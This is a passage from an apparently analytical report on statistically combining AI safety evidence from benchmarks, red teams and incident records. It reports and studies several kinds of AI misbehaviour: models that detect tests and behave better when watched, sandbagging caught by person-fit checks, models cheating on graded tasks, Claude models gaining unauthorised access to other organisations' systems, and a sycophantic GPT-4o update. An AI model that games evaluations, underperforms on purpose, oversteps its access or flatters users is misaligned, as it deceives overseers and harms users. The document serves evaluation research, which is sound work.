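A third approach alters the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested or monitored. The model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with the signals suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two older Claude models did normally. Suppressing a signal may disturb more than the belief it represents, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that an analyst should use a separate M for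 each kind of harm.

Without such experiments, evaluation awareness is hard to distinguish from real improvement. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Suppose the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 10% to 2%. The true rate may have fallen to 2%, or it may still be 10% in a model that now treats 80% of runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Repeating the same test would not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict a measured rate of 2%.

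Evaluation awareness also limits how much evidence a collection of tests can provide. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every test measures that one strategy, so adding up the evidence from each would overstate the total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test and behave well throughout. The probability of a clean record is then at least 10% for an unsafe model and at most 100% for a safe one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety can't exceed 10, however many clean tests the record contains.

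Incident records from ordinary use are less exposed to this problem, so they are worth keeping in a synthesis despite their many gaps. But they can still be affected. The cyberattack in AISI's test is itself an incident, and the model appears to have mistaken its real targets for part of the exercise.

### Shared judges and suppliers

A judge that misses some harmful answers will lower the measured rate of harmful answers in every test that uses it, and one that flags harmless answers will raise that rate. The benchmark and the red team will then agree because they share the judge's errors. Ulurmak and Kurban list self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answers too highly, among the known weaknesses of language models as judges. A developer that uses one of its own models to grade the others could therefore get overly favorable results from several tests at once.

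Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The two judges that mistook a safe kind of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, for instance, would have confirmed each other's error. If three judges each miss 20% of harmful answers independently and the majority decides, the panel misses about 10%. But if 15% of harmful answers are of a kind that none of the three can recognise, and the judges miss the others independently, the panel misses about 16%, even though each judge still misses 20% overall. The panel then loses most of the benefit of having three judges, and its wrong but unanimous verdicts on the unrecognised answers look like the strongest evidence in the data.

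Judges may also share an error because they read the same misleading text. When peralice first looked at the Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, the solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had given, and the difference mattered. Anyone who checked the grader by reading only the model's descriptions would have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

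The same problem can affect incident records, because developers increasingly use AI models to find incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of them in July by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

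This is reassuring, but finding all four known cases is a small test of a search. A search that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the work of Claude models. If the reviewer tends to accept the same bad reasons as the agent, it could miss the cases where those reasons did the most harm. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that this happened, and an independent reviewer could check a sample of the 9.2 million to find out.

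AISI took a more direct approach with its automated monitor for cheating. Staff identified examples of cheating by hand, measured how many the monitor missed, and reported the monitor's counts as lower limits. An analyst can put this miss rate, with its uncertainty, into the equation for each source that uses the monitor. The miss rate is then a parameter those sources share, as the accuracy of the laboratory's test would be for two blood surveys.

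Anthropic's four incidents also had a common cause. All of them happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. For estimating how often a model breaks into real systems, the incidents are closer to one cluster of observations than to four independent ones, even though a database might list them separately. If the partner had instead mistakenly blocked an action that would have worked in real use, several developers' tests could all have understated the risk.

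### Gaps that several tests have in common

Every benchmark starts from somebody's list of harms. An automated red team may start from the same list, since HarmBench supplies both harmful goals for attackers and prompts for testing refusals. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that automated attackers can search such a list faster and more cheaply than people but are poor at noticing omissions. A category missing from the list will be absent from both the benchmark score and the attack success rate. If the missing requests are riskier than those on the list, both measures will understate the harm rate across all requests.

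Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital that checked one oximeter against another calibrated the same way would have found that the two agreed.

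Gaikwad looked for a similar gap in AI tests by machine-translating 75 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then sending the English and translated versions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. A second model classified none of the 75 English answers as unsafe, but it classified 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) as unsafe.

The paper reports a probability of 0.0013 for a gap this large if the true rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from 75 requests in five translations. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. The gap with Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe answers at 5, would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the gap with Bengali, which had 8, about 0.3% of the time. So the difference is probably real, at least in the judge's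 verdicts.

It is less certain whether the answers were really unsafe. The judge may make more mistakes outside English, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind that language's highest rate. Machine translation may also have changed the requests. Gaikwad presents the result as proof that a gap exists in one model, and it supports little more than that.

If a fifth of the harmful requests to a chatbot came in these five languages and the rates held, about 1.9% of all harmful requests would get an unsafe answer. An English benchmark and an English red team would both measure a rate near zero, and incident databases, which rely heavily on English-language news, would include few of the failures. All three kinds of evidence could therefore agree in a synthesis while missing most of these failures.

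Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with queries from ordinary users. The benchmark prompts were much more similar to each other than to the queries, and Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible requests.

The evidence for redundancy is mixed. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as each was from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so by that standard they are not especially close. But they could differ a good deal and still omit the same things.

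Kaur points out that however similar a benchmark's prompts are to real requests, an analyst must assume some connection between the two before using a clean result to put an upper limit on the real failure rate. If two benchmarks need the same assumption and it is false, both will mislead.

### When a finding becomes training data

Developers can use red-team findings to train the next version of a model to refuse the requests that worked. They can also add those requests to a benchmark to check that the problem stays fixed. Incidents lead to new training and tests in the same way. This is good practice, but it makes later benchmark results depend on the earlier findings and incidents.

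Suppose a red team discovers that a model gives harmful answers to requests in an unusual form. The developer trains the model on 100 examples and then tests it on the same 100, and it refuses them all. The model may have learned to avoid the harm in general or only to refuse those particular wordings, a distinction Kaur also makes. It would almost certainly pass in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and would be even with 1,000 trained examples.

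Testing on ten new requests would give the developer more information than testing on any number of old ones. If a model that learned only the old requests fails on 20% of new ones in the same form, and a model with a general fix fails on 1%, then ten refusals out of ten are about 8.4 times as probable under the general fix.

Selecting test items because a model failed them also makes the model appear to improve when it is retested, even without any training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts. Testers send each prompt once and keep the 100 or so that fail as a new benchmark. If they run the unchanged model again, it will fail on about one of the 100. The failure rate appears to fall from 100% to 1% because the testers selected prompts that the model had failed by chance. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, a test made of prompts that earlier models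 had failed was a very poor guide to changes in real use, and this selection effect may be one reason.

Public benchmarks can also enter training data by accident, which is known as contamination. According to several surveys cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, contamination makes models look better on the benchmark than on new material. A contaminated safety benchmark would usually make a model look safer than it is. Two benchmarks published on the same websites may enter training data together, so agreement between them is not evidence that either is uncontaminated.

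Feedback can also leave some gaps open longer than others. Gaikwad notes that a 2023 study got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 79% of attempts using other languages, far above the 9.3% in the 2026 experiment, and thinks developers may have used the earlier findings in training. The comparison is loose, because the models, requests and judges all differed. Gaikwad argues more convincingly that developers can fix only the failures somebody reports, and that people who speak less common languages or have no contact with the company are less likely to be heard. Faster fixes would then improve only the areas that tests and incident records already cover.

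The simplest precaution is to record the date of every source, the version of the model it tested and whether the developer had already trained the model on its test items. A red-team result from March and a benchmark result from June on a retrained model are estimates of different quantities. If the benchmark includes the March findings, the analyst should leave those items out or give them their own failure rate, and use the remaining items to estimate the failure rate for other users' requests.

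### What the remedies have shown

**Held-out tests.** Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts private and control who can use them, so that developers can't train on them. Evaluators should also report how the model does against types of attack that its training didn't include. Writing new benchmarks doesn't solve the problem for long. In one study that Ulurmak and Kurban describe, the top models' scores had bunched together on 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Some of that bunching will reflect better models rather than training on the test prompts. Keeping prompts private also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that an unfamiliar task is a test.

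**Independent teams.** An outside team is useful to the extent that it has different data, methods and assumptions, and having a different employer doesn't guarantee any of these differences. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though they expect different terms in future. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say that their conclusions didn't change while Anthropic was reviewing the text. But they could hardly have detected an error in data they had not seen. A synthesis that counted the report and the review as two sources would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

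Wider access has already been useful. Anthropic found its missing transcripts, and through them the fourth incident, while gathering material to share with METR. But developers decide whether to grant access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

Gaikwad thinks that outsiders' backgrounds matter more than their institutions. The evidence is partly historical. Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics that academic cryptographers had spent two decades studying. The thieves exploited faulty installations and careless procedures. Later, researchers who knew about hardware found ways to extract secret keys from a device's timing and power use, a kind of attack the mathematicians had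 not been looking for.

A reference model is a model that evaluators know has a particular fault, often because they put it there. Chemists use positive controls in the same way. If a test fails to detect a substance in a sample known to contain it, the test's other negative results mean little. Running several evaluations on the same reference model shows whether they tend to miss the same fault, which their agreement on an ordinary model can't show.

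The main difficulty is that reference models may be easier to catch than unsafe models outside the laboratory. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of reference models and 10% of safe ones, so that a failed attack divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If those models outside the laboratory recognise half of such attacks as tests and behave well, the success rate against them is 45%, and a failed attack divides the odds by only 1.6. A better reference model would have the fault and also hide it when it detected a test.

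**Tests built from real traffic.** Test prompts taken from real conversations have fewer of the artificial features that let a model recognise a test, and they cover what users ask instead of what a benchmark's designers thought of. Simulating deployment in this way predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour far better than a set of difficult prompts did. Real traffic can also be used to check the tests themselves. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison showed that their safety tests made agents look worse than they were, which few people would have guessed. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real traffic, and repeated measurements of it could supply a prior for the bias that its tests share.

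Psychologists use **person-fit statistics**, which build on item response theory, to spot test-takers whose answers are inconsistent, for example because they copied some of them. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 answers two items with a discrimination of 2, one easy (difficulty −2) and one hard (difficulty 2). It has a 96% chance of passing the easy item and failing the hard one, and about a 0.03% chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the reverse pattern suggests that something other than ability affected the answers.

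Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a misleading impression of itself during a test. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then had them answer 196 HarmBench requests. Some models received this instruction for every request, some only for requests in their weakest category of harm, and some only for requests containing a trigger phrase. The researchers set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

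| Where the model was told to be cautious | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

The check caught at least 80% of runs with the selective kinds of sandbagging under each of three wordings of the instruction. Models that were cautious throughout were harder to catch because their answers looked like those of a stricter model. Comparing each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs across all three kinds of sandbagging.

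A flag is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model sandbagged. If 1 model in 20 sandbagged in its weakest category, about a third of the flagged models would be sandbagging (0.045 out of 0.14) and the rest would be false alarms. The experiment used models following a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

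The comparison with an earlier estimate can also fail if the model recognised the earlier test and behaved cautiously then too. Both estimates would contain the same error, and subtracting one from the other would cancel it out. To detect the error, an evaluator would need an estimate from a time or setting in which the model had no reason to think anyone was testing it.

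## A worked synthesis of one harm rate from three sources

The following example uses invented data to show how much biases and shared errors can change an estimate. A company's chatbot answers questions about combining medicines, and an analyst wants to know what share of these questions get a dangerous answer. A benchmark, a red team and a set of incident reports each provide evidence about this harm rate, but their raw rates differ by a factor of up to 750.

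| Source | Harms counted | Raw rate per 1,000 | Logarithm of the rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2 in 2,000 answers | 1 | −3.00 | 0.31 |
| Red team | 3 in 100 tries | 30 | −1.52 | 0.25 |
| Incident reports | 40 from 1,000,000 questions | 0.04 | −4.40 | 0.07 |

The red team tried each of its 100 goals once, so its result is already a rate per try. The analyst has removed duplicate and false reports from the incident count.

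The logarithms are to base 10, so −3 means a rate of 1 in 1,000. The unknown, θ, is the logarithm of the true harm rate and has a flat prior. When harms are rare, the standard error of a log rate is about 0.434/√k, where k is the number of harms counted.

The calculation treats each log rate as normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation when counts are small. It gives the benchmark a 95% interval of 0.25 to 4.0 per 1,000, while an exact method gives 0.12 to 3.6. A real analysis would use exact likelihoods, but readers can check the normal version with a calculator.

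### Pooling the raw rates

Suppose the analyst assumes that all three sources measure θ without bias. The inverse-variance weights are then proportional to the number of harms each source counted. Their ratio is 2:3:40, so the incident reports get 89% of the total weight.

The pooled estimate is 7.2 harmful answers per 100,000 questions, with an interval from 5.4 to 9.6. This estimate is precise but almost certainly wrong, because at that rate the red team would have had less than a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding three or more times in 100 tries.

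A conflict test makes the problem obvious. For the benchmark and the red team, the difference between the log rates divided by its standard error is:

z = (3.00 − 1.52) / √(0.31² + 0.25²) ≈ 3.7

In the sense used by Presanis and colleagues, this corresponds to a conflict p-value of about 0.0002. The incident reports conflict even more strongly with both tests (z = 4.4 for the benchmark and 11 for the red team).

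The data determined this estimate only because the analyst had assumed that a report, a benchmark failure and a successful attack were interchangeable. Forty reports give a precise estimate of how often people report harm, which can differ from how often harm occurs.

### Adding a bias for the red team and the reports

The analyst now adds two bias parameters. Because red-teamers look for prompts that work, the analyst guesses that their prompts are about 10 times as likely as ordinary questions to produce a harmful answer. The analyst also guesses that users report about 1 in 32 harmful answers. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these biases are +1 and −1.5. The analyst gives each a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 95% range runs from about 1 to 95 for the red-team factor and from about 1 in 3 to 1 in 300 for the reporting rate.

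The two-source formula for a biased measurement extends to three. Subtracting the expected biases gives rates per 1,000 of 1.0 for the benchmark, 3.0 for the red team and 1.3 for the reports. The combined estimate is 1.3 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.8. The z comparing the benchmark with the red team falls to 0.75, so they no longer conflict.

Most of that fall comes from the expected factor of 10, which would reduce z to 1.2 even if the analyst were certain of it. The rest comes from the extra uncertainty. The fall is not evidence that the factor is right, and if the analyst had chosen the factor to make the sources agree, their agreement would not be evidence of anything.

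The data haven't changed, but the new estimate is 18 times the pooled one, mostly because of the analyst's guess about reporting. The analyst also chose to leave only the benchmark without a bias parameter, which is why it now has 60% of the weight. The data raised the estimated red-team factor from 10 to about 20, because the red team's adjusted rate was still higher than the other two, but left the estimate for reporting at about 1 in 32.

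An analyst can estimate the red-team factor instead of guessing it if earlier models have been through both testing and real use. Williams and colleagues tried something similar with prompts that had made earlier OpenAI models misbehave. They fitted a straight line between the logarithms of earlier models' test scores and their real rates of misbehaviour, then used it to predict the real rates for GPT-5.4. The line was usable, but their simulation of real conversations was more accurate for six of the nine categories of harmful content.

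### An error that both tests share

The benchmark and the red team might both be wrong in the same direction, for example because the chatbot recognises tests or because the same judge grades both. The chatbot could plausibly recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

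To represent this, the analyst adds the same error, u, to the equations for both tests. The error is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it would not be unusual for the tests to overstate or understate the harm rate by a factor of about 3. This isn't especially cautious, because the forecasts by Williams and colleagues generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates, even though they came from real users' conversations rather than prompts written for a test.

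The estimate stays at 1.3 per 1,000, but the interval widens to between 0.2 and 7.0. The z comparing the benchmark with the red team is still 0.75, because u cancels out.

The estimate barely moved because the invented data happen to give similar rates for the two tests together (1.29 per 1,000) and the adjusted reports (1.26), so changing their weights has little effect. But the reports' share of the weight has risen from 22% to 56%, which makes the guess about reporting much more important.

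### A different guess about reporting

Suppose a colleague thinks users report only 1 in 1,000 harmful answers, and is as sure of this as the analyst was of 1 in 32. With the colleague's figure, the adjusted reports imply 40 harmful answers per 1,000 questions. The table compares all five versions and includes a column for a company that would withdraw the chatbot if the rate exceeded 5 per 1,000.

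| Version | Estimate per 1,000 | 95% interval | Chance that the rate exceeds 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.10 | Almost none |
| Biases, 1 in 32 reported | 1.3 | 0.4 to 3.8 | 0.6% |
| The same, with a shared error | 1.3 | 0.2 to 7.0 | 6% |
| Biases, 1 in 1,000 reported | 2.8 | 0.9 to 8.1 | 14% |
| The same, with a shared error | 8.8 | 1.6 to 48 | 74% |

Without the shared error, the colleague's guess roughly doubles the estimate, because the benchmark limits the increase. With the shared error, the estimate rises about sevenfold. The model attributes the disagreement almost equally to the two uncertain quantities. It estimates that both tests understate the harm by a factor of about 4.4, and that users report about 1 in 230 harmful answers rather than 1 in 1,000.

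The z for the benchmark and the red team is 0.75 in all four versions with biases, so it can't help the company choose among those versions. Comparing the reports with the two tests combined is more useful. With the colleague's guess of 1 in 1,000, this comparison gives a z of 2.6 without the shared error. That is a fairly clear conflict, so the data count against the guess as long as the tests are trustworthy. With the shared error, z falls to 1.96, on the edge of the usual threshold, because the tests may be wrong rather than the guess.

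The company's decision turns on the reporting share and the shared error, and none of the three sources measures either of them directly.

### Which measurement to make next

The model can also estimate how much a new measurement would help before anyone pays for it. The next table starts from the version with a shared error and 1 in 32 harms reported, whose 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 5.5 to the estimate multiplied by 5.5. Each row assumes that the new results match the current estimate.

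| New evidence | Factor either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| Ten times as many red-team tries | 5.5 |
| Ten times as many benchmark prompts | 5.0 |
| Unlimited data from all three sources | 4.9 |
| Shared error known to within a standard deviation of 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 random real questions, accurately graded | 2.7 |
| Reporting share known to within a standard deviation of 0.1 | 1.7 |
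| 20,000 random real questions, accurately graded | 1.5 |

Even unlimited data of the existing kinds would hardly narrow the interval. An analyst who left out the shared error would conclude the opposite about the benchmark, because in a model without that error, ten times as many prompts would cut the factor from 2.9 to 1.5. The omission would make the interval too narrow and lead the company to spend its money on the wrong test.

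The reporting share is hard to measure. To estimate it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the analyst would need to trace about 600 known harmful answers, of which about 19 would have led to a report. Finding 600 harmful answers in random traffic would mean grading about 470,000 questions, and by then the analyst would already know the harm rate. Tracing makes sense only if harmful answers can be found more easily, for example in a hospital's records of poisonings, but those cases may be more likely than others to be reported.

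Grading real questions is therefore the best choice. Grading as many real questions as the benchmark has prompts would narrow the interval more than adding 18,000 prompts to the benchmark. But the grading must not share the tests' error. If that error comes entirely from a faulty judge and the company uses the same judge on 20,000 real questions, the factor falls only to 5.0. Having pharmacists check a sample of the judge's verdicts would be a sensible precaution.

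### Published Bayesian tools

Several groups have published Bayesian models for AI evaluation data that cover parts of this calculation. The most developed is AISI's *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework for hierarchical models in which answers are grouped by benchmark, benchmarks by subject area, and subject areas under an AI model's overall performance. Each benchmark gets its own estimate, but partial pooling pulls the estimates toward a common average, most strongly where data are scarce.

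One of their examples resembles the problem with the 40 incident reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions, with an estimated success rate of 47%, and 6,768 reasoning questions, with an estimated rate of 84%. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by more than five to one. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two rates, with a much wider interval.

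But a model with partial pooling still needs bias parameters. A simple hierarchical model of the medicine data that treated the three sources as interchangeable would estimate about 1 harmful answer per 1,000, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 44. This estimate is close to the later ones only because the red team's upward bias and the reports' downward bias happen to be similar in size. The model can't correct for people under-reporting harm unless the analyst builds that into it.

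Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, come closer to a bias parameter. Their model, also from AISI, estimates how good the answers are and how harshly an automated judge scores them at the same time. In the simplest case:

score on a hidden scale = average + β × grader

The model codes the automated judge as +1 and a human expert as −1, so the judge's bias relative to the expert is 2β. Further terms can test whether a judge favours its own answers or longer ones. The model can estimate the bias because the expert and the judge grade the same answers. A benchmark and an incident database that disagree lack this overlap. The examples use simulated data. The method also treats the expert as the standard, so it can't reveal a mistake that the expert and the judge both make.

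Other statistical models account for prompts that resemble each other. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by the similarity of their text and give each group one success rate. They found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, their correction changed the success rates against two small language models from 31% and 21% to 26% and 24%, removing most of the apparent difference.

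If the medicine benchmark were as repetitive as their worst case, its variance would be roughly 5.6 times as large. Including the two biases but no shared error would raise the estimate to 1.6 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.4. The correction also changes the estimand, because it gives every group of prompts equal weight. An analyst who wants the rate among real users would have to weight each group by how often people ask such questions.

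*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing what to measure next. The method keeps a separate estimate of the failure rate for each prompt and repeatedly chooses the prompt whose next answer should reduce the overall uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43% to 44% fewer answers than testing every prompt equally often. On a set of 100 harmful requests it offered little advantage, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. It would probably offer little advantage on a benchmark with 2 harms in 2,000 answers for the same reason. The method also chooses only between prompts in one benchmark, whereas the company in the example has to choose between kinds of evidence.

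Few evaluators use even these tools. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a rate without an interval, and *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". Not everyone thinks evaluators need Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a frequentist package, although its developers acknowledge that one of the intervals they recommend is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

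None of these tools combines a benchmark with red-team results and incident records. AISI's package, *HiBayES*, is designed for logs from Inspect, its own testing program. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting red-team results from automated tests as future work. HiBayES runs on NumPyro, a general-purpose package that could fit the three-source model in a few dozen lines of code, so software isn't the main obstacle.

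The inputs are harder to get. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information about dependence between trials that an analyst would need to interpret the results.

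## How developers and evaluators weigh conflicting evidence today

Developers and evaluators combine conflicting evidence into overall judgements about AI models, usually by argument rather than calculation. Much of this reasoning appears in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests, safeguards and release.

### From many tests to one verdict

Anthropic's policy for the most serious risks sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the company's staff decide whether each new model crosses them. Two of the thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

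Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it draws on automated tests, expert red teams, outside assessments and uplift trials for these decisions. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a task. The red-team experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0.

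Anthropic did not say which of the chemists was right. It noted that no expert had yet rated any of its models as equal to a world-leading expert, a claim that depends only on the highest score. But three chemists are a very small sample. Even if 63% of all such chemists would give the top score, there would be about a 5% chance that none of three chosen at random would. Anthropic had other reasons for deciding that the model had not crossed CB-2, including the model's weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

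Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models and states likelihoods in words. One claim is that unnoticed, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it: such misalignment is unlikely given experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with deliberately bad training, somewhat unlikely given how the company trained these models, and unlikely given its alignment tests.

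How much four such judgements together lower the probability depends on how much evidence they share. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and each judgement started from a probability of 50%. If the four rest on independent evidence, together they imply a probability of about 1.8%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the probability stays near 20%. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which could weaken at least two of the four judgements at once.

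Outside evaluators also give verdicts in words. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one programming task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. An analyst should therefore treat METR's verdict and Anthropic's own as overlapping evidence.

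The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, thinks these verdicts come down to intuition. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," but concedes that the decisions are mostly good. One exception, in Mowshowitz's view, was the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for automating research. In September, one of Anthropic's tests had been whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

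If those two figures measure the same thing, 1.9 is a poor reason to conclude that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, centered on 1.9 and with 3 as the top of its 95% interval, there is a 41% chance that the true factor is above 2.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

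OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the evidence the company had before releasing a new version of its model. The company's offline tests (benchmarks, in the sense used here) generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model felt its behaviour was slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

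The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

An evidence synthesis would have started with an assessment of what each source could show about sycophancy. The offline tests did not measure it, so their results would probably have looked equally good whether or not the model was sycophantic, and their likelihood ratio was close to 1. People tend to like agreeable answers, so their approval in the A/B test was, if anything, evidence that the model was sycophantic.

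The A/B test also relied partly on the kind of user feedback that may have contributed to the fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. A model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well when judged by similar ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

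The estimated risk depends heavily on whether evaluators count users' approval as evidence for or against sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates are badly sycophantic. Testers feel that something is off in 60% of those and in 20% of sound updates, a likelihood ratio of 3. Users prefer 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the sound ones, a ratio of 1.5. Together, the two results raise the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 33%. Someone who wrongly assumed that users' approval was five times as likely for a sound update as for a sycophantic one would get 6%.

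The synthesis could not have supplied those numbers, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, far too few to show how often a tester's unease turns out to be justified. The synthesis also could not have assessed sycophancy unless someone had included it as a latent variable, which would have been easy because sycophancy was already a known concern. If nobody had thought of the fault, the testers' vague unease would have been the only evidence of it, and the statistical model would have had no parameter that this evidence could inform.

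### Strong benchmarks and struggling novices

By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised the fear that they could teach beginners to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience and worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

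Participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

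The main result is only weak evidence that the benchmarks were wrong. The observed pattern of nine successes is about 2.6 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they doubled the completion rate, using the underlying rate that best fits each hypothesis. Someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would then put 72% on no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

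The researchers then did something close to an evidence synthesis by fitting a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that the language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The trial therefore points to a modest benefit, although the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

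The benchmarks and the trial have different estimands. A biology benchmark estimates how often a model answers an expert's question correctly. The trial estimates how much better a beginner does at the bench. To connect them, an analyst would need something like this chain:

benefit of a question = chance the novice asks it × chance the answer is right × chance the novice can carry it out

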